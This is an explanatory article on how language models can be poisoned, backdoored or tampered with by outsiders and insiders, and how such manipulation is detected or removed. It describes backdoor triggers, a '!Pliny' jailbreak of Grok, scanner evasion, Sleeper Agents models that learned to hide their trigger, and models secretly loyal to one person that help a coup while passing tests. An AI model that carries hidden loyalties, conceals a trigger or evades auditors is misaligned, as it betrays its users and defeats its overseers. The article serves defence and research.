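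A bank that downloads a model directly from a trusted developer and compresses it in-house relies on fewer unknown parties than one that downloads a compressed version from an anonymous account. It still depends on everything the developer used. Semgrep compares this dependence to a trick that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984. Thompson altered a compiler, the program that turns readable code into something a computer can run, so that it secretly added a backdoor to other programs and to new versions of itself. Reading the compiler's source code would not have revealed the change.

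Programmers can check for Thompson's attack by rebuilding the compiler with an independent one and comparing the results. flyingpenguin says the equivalent for a language model is to retrain it from verified data, which outsiders can do only for a fully open model. Retraining would help catch a publisher who had secretly altered the weights after training, but it would not catch poison in the published data, because the retrained model would learn the same backdoor.

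A signature shows who published the files and that they haven't changed since, but it can't show whether the model was poisoned either. A developer that unknowingly trained on poisoned text would sign the resulting model in good faith, and a dishonest publisher can sign a poisoned model too. The xz Utils releases that contained the backdoor carried the valid signature of Jia Tan, the maintainer who had planted it.

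## What if the developer or an insider manipulates the model?

Jia Tan could sign the compromised xz releases because the project had already made Jia Tan a maintainer. An employee of an AI company can have similar power over a model, as can a hacker who steals that employee's password, and the company's leaders have even more power.

### What an insider can do that an outsider can't

Suppose the teapot prankster stops publishing web pages and gets a job at the developer. The prankster can add a few hundred conversations about Brindlewick directly to the fine-tuning data, late enough that little training remains to weaken their effect. With enough computing power, the prankster can also privately train several versions of the model and keep the one that works best. Afterwards, the prankster can delete the conversations and edit the logs so that an investigator finds only clean data.

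Dave Banerjee of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, argues that insiders have a particular advantage in post-training because most of its data is private. They can also study the developer's filters and write data that will pass them.

That data may look harmless even to a careful reader. Subliminal learning is one example, and Banerjee describes another, called an inductive backdoor. Researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. No single fact identified Hitler, but the model took on a Hitler persona and became broadly harmful. The researchers trained another model to act like the friendly robot in *Terminator 2*. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film came out, it adopted the goals of that film's murderous robot, though no training example had shown it doing so.

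An insider with access to the company's servers could replace the finished weights with a poisoned version without touching the training data. Crude damage to the weights should be easy to spot, because developers save checkpoints and record the model's error at each one. Banerjee suspects, though, that companies in a hurry may not look. A precise edit is harder to catch this way. When Mithril changed GPT-J's answer about the moon landing, the model's score on a standard test barely moved.

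### Slants, backdoors and loyalties

A manipulated model can have a political slant, favouring a party, government or point of view in its ordinary answers. Banerjee worries least about this, since anyone can look for a slant by asking the model many political questions. That seems right for a strong, consistent slant, but a weak one, or one that appears only in certain languages, could go unnoticed for longer.

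An insider could also install a simple backdoor, but the more widely it triggers, the harder it is to hide. If a model writes insecure code for every American company, it will have many victims, but testers will probably catch it. They will probably miss a backdoor that triggers only when the input contains "var_47", but then only projects containing that text are at risk. An attacker who has already broken into a company could add the text to its code. A backdoor could also work like a password that turns off the model's refusals for one person.

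Banerjee thinks one released model, xAI's Grok 4, has already acquired a backdoor by accident. A well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator had posted many jailbreaks on X, Grok 4 was trained on posts from X, and typing "!Pliny" was enough to remove its safeguards. But Grok can also search X, so someone would have to repeat the test with search turned off to be sure that training was the cause.

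A model with a hidden loyalty would work for a particular person or government without needing a trigger. It would decide when to help that person or government and when to behave normally. This takes much more ability than a simple backdoor does, because the model has to understand its situation, plan ahead and avoid suspicion. Banerjee thought existing models could not do this but expected that later ones would soon be able to.

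### The argument about secret loyalties

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought made the best-known case for taking such loyalties seriously in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who seize power have always needed the help of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse.
2. As AI systems take over this work, a would-be dictator will need fewer people.
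3. Someone with enough control over a leading developer could train its models to serve that person secretly while passing every test.
4. Those models would help build their successors and could give them the same loyalty.
5. Armies and governments would adopt the models, which could then help their master take power.

The third step assumes that training can reliably give a model a chosen loyalty, and that other people would find it very hard to prove that the loyalty exists. Banerjee finds both assumptions plausible but is fairly unsure of them. They partly conflict, because a plotter would want to confirm that the training had worked before relying on it for a coup, and a test that confirmed this might also reveal the loyalty to an auditor. But the plotter knows whom the model is meant to serve and can test for that loyalty specifically, while an auditor would have to consider everyone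 the model might serve.

The experimental evidence is indirect. In *Sleeper Agents*, planted behaviour survived safety training, but the model only responded to a date in its prompt and did not pursue anyone's interests over a long period. Nobody has publicly reported finding a deployed model that does so.

Davidson and his co-authors expect AI to do more and more of the work on leading models, which would leave fewer people in a position to object to manipulation. That would weaken the argument that one of the hundreds of people involved would probably notice or talk. Bengio and colleagues report in the *Singapore Consensus* that leading developers already use AI increasingly to oversee AI, even in safety evaluations, and that the people in charge may struggle to verify the oversight. A disloyal model assigned to check its successor could approve one with the same loyalty.

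The fifth step looks the easiest to block. An army could buy models from competing companies and require human approval for the use of force, so a loyalty hidden in one company's model would not be enough to carry out the step.

Davidson has put the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10 percent over the next 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. That figure also covers coups by leaders whose AI systems are openly loyal to them and by small groups with exclusive access to powerful AI, so the chance of a coup through secret loyalties alone would be lower. The estimate is a personal judgement because there are no past cases to count, but the potential harm is large enough that even a much smaller probability would justify precautions.

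### The unauthorised change to Grok

In one well-documented case, an insider changed an AI product without retraining it, by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator adds to every conversation. On 14 May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on X, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change required Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said it violated company policy and had bypassed the normal review, but did not name the person responsible.

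It was the second such problem in three months. In February, users had found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee had added it without asking anyone.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team monitor its answers around the clock. The incident shows that somebody could get around xAI's existing review process and change the prompt used by the public version of Grok. It doesn't show that the same person could have altered Grok's training data or weights. The change was easy to reverse, because xAI only had to restore the old text. It was also unusually easy to notice, because Grok brought up South Africa when people had asked about something else. If the instruction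 had applied only to questions about one politician, users might have taken much longer to notice.

### The Anthropic rulings

A developer's power to change a model after selling access to it became a legal issue in the United States in 2026. Anthropic had asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

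In August, a federal court in California had ruled against the government in a case about a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it had lost in September, according to The Next Web. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

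The majority was right that a company that runs its own model can change it later, but this is true of every company that supplies AI as a service, so it does not explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. The government could answer that Anthropic had already named military uses it objected to. But Anthropic stated those objections openly, while the people in Davidson's scenario hide what they have done to the model.

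### Chinese models with undisclosed data

A government that wants a model nobody else can change could download an open-weight one. It would still have to trust whatever the developer did before releasing the weights.

DeepSeek has published its models' weights but only a partial account of their training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* notes that DeepSeek's disclosures don't make clear which data the company itself crawled from the web and which came from existing public datasets. DeepSeek has said that it did not intentionally use text generated by OpenAI's models in the last phase of pretraining. But it also said that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers from those models, so even the developer may not know everything that has influenced its model.

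In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. They found that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use but hard to track, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into a product without saying where it came from. They also warned that Chinese models can differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The committees want the United States to build its own alternative, and their warning is not evidence that anyone has planted a backdoor, although tests have found a political slant in Chinese models.

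### Testing for a political slant

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI asked 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

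In December 2025 CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since September, so the two months' scores are not comparable.

CAISI's later evaluations of Chinese models focused on other topics. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) added tests of safeguards and resistance to hijacking, but none of political narratives. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) focused on hacking.

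More recently, the testing company Vals AI published *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), which put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models in five languages or scripts. Some Chinese models openly criticised the Chinese government. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and said that the United Nations and others had documented the violations.

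The slant depended heavily on how the researchers prompted the models. Most of the models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, but the gap was much larger for Chinese models. Telling a model that it was working for a company in the United States generally reduced the slant, and running Chinese models as coding agents seemed to reduce it too. A tester at an American company who asks only in English may therefore see less of the slant than a user in China would.

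Refusals are also a poor measure of slant. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions instead. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen had "no memory of Tiananmen Square". Slanted language can also appear in routine work. Ozerov found that some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China.

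None of these tests can show how much of the slant is deliberate. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", so developers have a legal reason to train for this slant. But Waight and colleagues found that state media in ordinary training data can produce a similar slant, even if nobody at the company intends it. The slant in OpenAI's image model probably arose in a similar way, since the company has no obvious reason to promote Beijing's position on Taiwan.

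### Political words and insecure code

A political slant can affect work that has nothing to do with politics. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks. It added details to the system prompt that should have made no difference, such as that the code was for a financial institution or that its users were in Taiwan. It tried 121 combinations of these details, including none at all, and ran each task five times with each combination, for 30,250 prompts in total. Another language model rated the security of the code, and a human analyst who checked 85 of the responses found that it had identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy.

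Without added details in the prompt, 19 percent of R1's programs were vulnerable. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 percent. That is about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred, a relative increase of 43 percent, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50 percent.

Each combination produced only 250 programs, so the Tibet figure is based on 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the usual rate. Among 121 combinations, a few might differ that much by chance. The pattern across related terms is better evidence, because mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, all led to significantly less secure code.

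In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a website for Uyghurs. The site worked, but R1 never added a real login check, so anyone could open the page for managing users' accounts. In 35 percent of repeated attempts, it also stored passwords insecurely. When CrowdStrike asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much milder.

R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. In its written reasoning, R1 sometimes planned the whole answer before refusing. CrowdStrike ran the published weights without DeepSeek's app or filters, so the refusals must have come from the weights.

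CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the party's line may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, which made its work worse in general when those words appeared. Training on insecure code had a similarly broad effect on the malicious teacher in the subliminal-learning experiments.

This explanation fits the results, but outsiders can't test it properly without knowing what data DeepSeek used in post-training. Insecure code endangers the organisation that receives it whatever the cause, but the cause matters for predicting where else the problem might appear. A side effect of political training should be scattered and unreliable, as this one was, whereas a saboteur would probably choose more valuable targets and try to make the flaws harder to see.

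### What a suspicious customer can check

| What the customer wants to know or do | Downloaded weights | Closed service |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has changed since testing | Compare the files' hashes | Rely on the provider |
| What system prompt and filters apply | The customer chooses them | Known only if the provider discloses them |
| Test without the developer watching | Yes | No |
| Examine the internal workings | Yes, with imperfect methods | No |
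| Read the training data | Only if the model is fully open | No |
| Correct a fault | Retrain or replace the model | Wait for the provider, which can fix it for everyone |

The third row matters if the customer suspects the developer. A dishonest provider could recognise a known tester's account and send its requests to a clean model. CAISI avoided that possibility with GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. It also cautioned that tests of Z.ai's service might give different results, so customers of that service can't be sure the findings apply to them.

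Published weights also let a customer try to remove a slant. Ozerov found that some modified versions of Qwen were less favourable to China than the original, though the slant sometimes came back. Removing a hidden loyalty or a backdoor this way would be harder, because the customer wouldn't know what to train against.

### Safeguards inside the company

A developer can make tampering harder with software that blocks any change to the training data, weights or system prompt until a second person approves it. xAI's experience suggests that a review process is not enough if an employee can bypass it. The developer should also keep its logs where the people who train the model can't edit them.

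Banerjee recommends a signed provenance record for each model, with hashes at every stage of training. The company should then keep comparing the weights on its servers with the approved version, which would expose a swap. If it also has a tamper-proof copy of the training data, it could run all of it through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour. This might reveal a backdoor and its trigger, but it would be expensive and could miss an inductive backdoor whose trigger never appears in the data.

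The security research organisation RAND has published a detailed plan for protecting model weights from theft. Banerjee says nobody has produced an equivalent for protecting models from tampering. The two problems need somewhat different defences, since an employee can poison a model without stealing anything.

These measures work better against a lone employee or a hacker than against the people who run the company. A chief executive could order a change to the model, choose who reviews it and dismiss anyone who objects. The records would then show that the change had the proper approval.

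## Can poisoning be detected or removed?

When a company's records don't show who manipulated a model, an examiner has to look for signs of the manipulation itself. Where they look depends on whether they have the training data, the weights or only the model's answers.

### Filtering the training data

Someone who has the data can try to remove the poison before training. Suppose an attacker gets 25,000 poisoned documents into a collection of a billion, and a filter catches 99 percent of them. The other 250 still reach the model, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 for a simple backdoor. If an attacker plants *N* documents and needs *k* of them to get through, the filter has to catch a share greater than

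1 − *k*/*N*

If 250 poisoned documents are enough for an attack, a filter must remove more than 99 percent of 25,000 planted documents, or more than 99.9 percent of 250,000, to prevent it. An attacker can therefore counter a better filter by planting more documents. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would have to catch nearly all the poisoned documents.

If the same filter wrongly flags 0.1 percent of clean documents, it will flag a million of them. The developer would lose little by deleting them, since Ai2 already discards most of the pages it collects. Finding out whether anyone had attacked the developer would be much harder. Only about 2.4 percent of the flagged documents would be poisoned, and one person spending a minute on each flagged document would need more than eight years of full-time work to check them all.

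Real filters are more likely to catch nearly all poison of the kind their designers had in mind and very little of any other kind than to catch a steady 99 percent of everything. Hu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write their poisoned documents on up to 10,000 technical topics. One document looked like a programmer's note about a routine repair, with the malicious command presented as an installation step. A filter that deleted every page with instructions to download and run a program would also delete much of the web's legitimate installation advice. Filters could more easily spot poison written as chat transcripts, but it worked far less well than poison written as ordinary prose.

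### Weighting sources and comparing snapshots

A developer can also limit the effect of poisoned text without recognising it, by relying less on text that anyone could have posted. If it uses only one in ten pages from anonymous websites, an attacker who plants text on such sites needs ten times as many pages to have the same effect.

Common Crawl supplied about three-quarters of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens, so a developer can't cut back very far on the open web without losing most of its data. Trusted sources can be poisoned too, for example through timed edits to Wikipedia. If a developer trains on its favourite sources several times, it also repeats any poison in them.

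The comparison of successive crawls that Graf and colleagues proposed for comments could cover all new text on a page. A developer could keep text that appears in both copies and hold back the rest for a few months. It could also search the new text for phrases that appeared on many unrelated sites at once. If "brindlewick" was on no pages in June and on 300 in December, the developer would have a reason to look at those pages, even if it knew nothing about teapots.

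This idea appears to be untested, and it has weaknesses. Common Crawl visits many pages for the first time, so there is no earlier copy to compare. New words also spread for harmless reasons, such as a product launch. A patient attacker could plant comments and wait for them to age. Dataset hashes don't solve this problem, because they only show that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded its hash.

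### Searching the weights for a trigger

People who download an open-weight model usually can't see its training data. They can instead look for a trigger, an input that makes the model behave strangely, but a scanner has to narrow the search because there are too many possible inputs to try. For example, Llama 2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so there are about 3 × 10²² (32,000⁵) possible five-token triggers.

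Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that exploits the tendency of models to memorise training text. The team found that models with backdoors reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. The scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue, using 510 different settings. The output often contains poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
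2. It finds strings of characters that recur in the output, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts these strings into short candidates, puts each in front of ordinary questions, and scores how much the model's processing resembles a response to a trigger. It keeps the ten most suspicious.
4. It checks whether any of the ten really changes the answers. If two dozen unrelated questions all get nearly the same reply, the candidate is probably a working trigger.

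The score in the third step is a weighted sum, averaged over the questions:

*L*(*x*) = *γA* + *δH* + *ζD*

*A* measures attention, which sets how much one token influences the processing of another. It is low when the candidate *x* has little influence on how the question's tokens are processed. *H* is mainly the entropy of the output, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is low when one possible next token has nearly all the probability. *D* is the average log-probability of the model's usual answer when the candidate is present, and it falls when the answer changes. The other three letters set how much each part counts. A trigger that always produces the same sentence should lower all three parts, so the scanner looks for low scores.

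Bullwinkel and colleagues tried the scanner on 47 models with backdoors, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger produced a fixed sentence, and the scanner caught 36. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner caught five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

Those results are good, but 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would have a 25 percent chance of flagging none of the 13 (0.9¹³), and it would flag around 100,000 of the million or more models on Hugging Face.

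Many backdoors are imprecise, which helps the scanner. In the smallest models, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, so the scanner didn't have to recover the whole trigger. One of its successes on insecure code was a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable programs. An attacker could make scanning harder by training the model to ignore inexact triggers.

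The tests also covered a narrow range of backdoors. All 47 models had one of two fixed triggers, and the team studied only backdoors added through fine-tuning. Poison planted in pretraining might not leak in the same way, especially if it was ordinary prose, because the scanner prompts the model to produce conversations. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context, and Microsoft says it can miss triggers that developers add to identify their own models.

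*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another search method, which doesn't need to set off the backdoor. On a model whose trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, the method's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of these activated the backdoor, but an investigator would have known from them roughly what to try.

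Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, read triggers from the weights without running the model. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two models with fewer than 400 million parameters. It failed on all 16 models in which the attacker had kept the changes away from the weights it examined and disguised the gap this left. In eight of those models the disguise was random noise, and the backdoor still worked every time. Results against attackers who don't know about a scanner are therefore weak evidence of how well it will work once it is public.

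### The 2024 trigger-hunting competition

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which outsiders searched for triggers planted in five versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The organisers had poisoned a quarter of the preference-training data so that adding a secret string to any request, even a harmful one, would make the model comply. For each model, entrants had to find a string that made its answers as harmful as possible, as scored by another model.

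The competition had 12 valid entries. Lower scores meant more harmful answers. The total across the five models was 12.0 with no trigger and −37.7 with the real triggers. The top three entries scored −33.4, −29.7 and −20.4. The runner-up found one trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly and another, "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", except for the exclamation mark.

The two leading entries used the same shortcut. A model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, and training on a trigger changes the embeddings of its tokens. All five models were trained from the same base model, so entrants could compare them to find tokens whose embeddings differed by an unusual amount. For four of the models, the winners narrowed about 32,000 candidate tokens to between 33 and 62, then tried combinations.

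Real investigators would have a harder time. The entrants knew that every model had a backdoor and what it did. The organisers also told them that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. Rando and colleagues note that an investigator is unlikely to have several matching models poisoned in different ways. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned Llama could compare it with Meta's original, but honest fine-tuning also changes embeddings.

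For one model, the winning team found a string that worked better than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it. So a string that defeats a model's safeguards doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor.

### Watching the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe tests a list of activations *h* by computing *w* · *h*, where *w* is a list of weights the examiner chooses, and flags the text when the result is high. One way to choose *w* is to record the activations for pairs of contrasting statements and take the average difference.

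In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple probes could detect when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave. Some worked despite being built from general statements that gave no hint of the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports an AUROC above 99 percent for these probes. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen case of imminent misbehaviour higher than a randomly chosen normal case.

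A probe can only react while the trigger is present, so a probe that detects nothing doesn't show that a model is clean. Probes are more useful for monitoring a model during everyday use. A company that runs an open-weight model can install one, but a customer of a closed service can't.

Probes can also miss a backdoor if they test for the wrong feature. The developers of the open model Gaperon-8B planted a harmless trigger in its pretraining data, a nine-token Latin sequence that makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) applied probes that identify the language of a text. These probes still classified the triggered text as English through the middle and later layers, so a defender checking those layers for French would not have detected the trigger.

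*LLM Forensics* (2026) had more success with similar backdoors in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers broke the models' activations down into simpler components and found some that separated triggered prompts from other text almost perfectly. But they already knew the triggers, which an investigator wouldn't. The components that best detected a trigger also weren't always the ones that controlled the behaviour, so switching them off might not disable the backdoor.

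In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers trained one copy of a model to describe a set of activations in English and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. In tests on a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with this tool were better at investigating the model than agents without it, and they could succeed without seeing its training data. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not honest or readable descriptions, so a plausible description can still be wrong.

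According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain models completely to research that can help safety work soon. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes their written reasoning less useful for monitoring. The team doesn't yet consider its tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

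### Backdoors that nobody can find

Better tools might eventually find most backdoors, but a mathematical result suggests that they can't find all of them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested.

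Their models are classifiers, which sort inputs into two classes, here written +1 and −1. With the key, the attacker can turn any input *x* into a very similar input *x*′ for which the backdoored model *h̃* gives the opposite answer:

*h̃*(*x*′) = −*h̃*(*x*)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model *h̃* from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient, roughly, if its running time doesn't grow too quickly with the size of the model.

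If the bank can only send queries, the theorem covers every classifier. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most of internet security does. The backdoored model checks whether certain digits of the input form a valid signature on the rest. If they do, it gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves like the original. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, so the bank can't find even one input on which the two models differ. Seeing some of the attacker's altered applications wouldn't help the bank create a new one.

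This construction might not fool someone who can inspect the weights, because the signature check has to be somewhere in the model. For that case, Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result about much simpler models. One kind uses random Fourier features and computes

*f*(*x*) = Σ *aᵢ* cos(*wᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*)

The model approves the loan if the total is positive. The training program picks each *wᵢ* and *bᵢ* at random and learns only the *aᵢ*. A dishonest trainer can choose *wᵢ* that look random but have a hidden relationship to a secret list of numbers *s*, so that adding *s* to the input shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(*θ* + π) = −cos *θ*, every term changes sign, so *f*(*x* + *s*) ≈ −*f*(*x*) and the decision flips.

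The bank can't detect this even with the weights, the training data and the supposedly random numbers. To tell the rigged numbers from truly random ones, it would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The team proves a similar result for random neural networks with one hidden layer. That proof assumes it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of points that someone has secretly connected to each other within a large set of randomly connected points.

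The theorem implies that publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that someone can find any backdoor in it, because for some models even unlimited access to the weights and the data is not enough. But it doesn't show that Kimi K3 or any other language model contains such a backdoor, or that anyone could build one. A language model has many layers of learned weights, and the proofs that assume access to the weights cover only simple classifiers whose features are random. The attacker also has to control the random numbers used in training, which a prankster who publishes web pages can't do. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces.

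*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives another reason to think that poisoning data is a weaker form of attack. An attacker labels training examples using a rule that determines which inputs are triggers. If training on those examples installs the backdoor, the training procedure must have learned the rule. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could learn it by running the same procedure, so an attacker could not install a rule that was too hard for such a defender to learn.

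Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the theorem. When the rule depended on one secret position in the text, the attacker and the defender both succeeded as they got more examples, but neither did better than chance when the rule depended on a hard cryptographic problem.

However, the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, and finding them is usually the hardest part. Kaneko's proof covers working out the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also assumes that the rule enters training only through labels, so it doesn't directly cover documents that state the rule in prose, as Hu and colleagues' did. Nor does it apply to someone who can write a secret key directly into the weights, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024. This suggests that insiders and dishonest publishers are better placed to create an undetectable backdoor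 than someone who can only post text online.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even an undetectable backdoor may be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing your hands, which gets rid of germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their method builds on an older trick for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers on a clock face with *n* hours, but gives the wrong answer for a random 15 percent of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, one can pick a random number *u*, use the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and use it again to add the results. The random number cancels out, so the total should still be *x* + *y*. All three calculations are right about 61 percent of the time (0.85³). Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the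 most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

A backdoored model works well on most inputs and badly on a few that the attacker has chosen. Without asking about a suspicious input directly, a defender can work out an answer for it from the model's answers to other inputs. For example, if house prices depend almost linearly on a home's features, the defender can ask the model about two random homes on a straight line through the suspicious one and calculate its price from theirs. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of a few bad answers. The defender only needs to query the model, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of features.

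The proofs apply when the right answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a Fourier-heavy function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. Language doesn't have this kind of structure, and nobody knows how to work out the right answer to a medical question by combining a model's answers to random other questions. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar methods could one day protect real models.

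### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

Customers of a closed model can usually only send it prompts and read the answers. If a share *q* of test prompts contains the trigger, the chance that at least one of *n* tests includes it is

1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*

For a trigger that appears in one prompt in a million, 10,000 tests have about a 1 percent chance of including it. For a particular random string of five tokens, even a billion tests would have almost no chance. Even when a test includes the trigger, the backdoor may not activate, and Hu and colleagues' rare-string backdoor seldom did on a single attempt.

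Test scores don't help either, because poisoned models usually score about as well as clean ones. Testers could also miss the file-path trigger, because a company that never uses paths containing "anthropic" would have no reason to type one.

Some scanners only need to query the model. One of them, ICLScan, puts a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks whether the model picks it up unusually easily, which its inventors found to be a sign of poisoning. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on their Llama 3.1 models, it caught about 42 percent of the poisoned ones, compared with 83 percent for Microsoft's scanner. To get even that result, they had to give ICLScan the backdoor's exact behavior, which a customer wouldn't know.

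### Retraining a poisoned model

People who can change a model's weights can try to train a backdoor away, even if they don't know the trigger, but the results vary widely. Training on clean examples that directly opposed Souly and colleagues' German backdoor nearly eliminated it in one model. Preference training and reinforcement learning left the file-path backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest agent almost unchanged.

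Safety training can even make a backdoor harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents*, researchers searched for prompts that made a backdoored model misbehave, then trained it to behave well on them. The model learned to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so it stopped misbehaving on similar prompts that might have exposed the backdoor.

More specialised training has done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a method called targeted latent adversarial training, which, without using the trigger, improved the removal of backdoors in the models tested. The trainer provokes bad behaviour by altering the model's activations, rather than by looking for words that provoke it, and then trains the model to behave well despite the alterations. But the trainer still needs some idea of what bad behaviour to provoke.

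Deleting the identified poisoned documents and retraining from scratch is the surest remedy, but also the most expensive. Going back to an earlier checkpoint may not avoid much retraining. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through training, the first will appear, on average, after only 0.4 percent of the run. The developer might be able to leave some of their influence in place, since 100 documents were too few to create the gibberish backdoor, but it would still have to return to a point about 40 percent of the way through and repeat the rest.

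Blocking a known trigger takes much less effort, and it may be enough if the trigger is a single rare word. Blocking fails if the backdoor responds to a writing style or a broad topic, because an attacker can always write new text in that style or on that topic. Blocking every file path that contains a company's name would also stop its employees from doing ordinary work.

### Checking an agent's actions

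An agent with a backdoor can harm a computer only through its actions, whatever the trigger is. Hu and colleagues therefore see checking those actions as a more practical defence than trying to guarantee clean data. A company can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, and give it access only to the files it needs. The company can also allow only approved commands, ask a person to confirm risky ones, or have another program screen each command before it runs. A rule against running programs from unknown websites would have stopped Hu and colleagues' attack.

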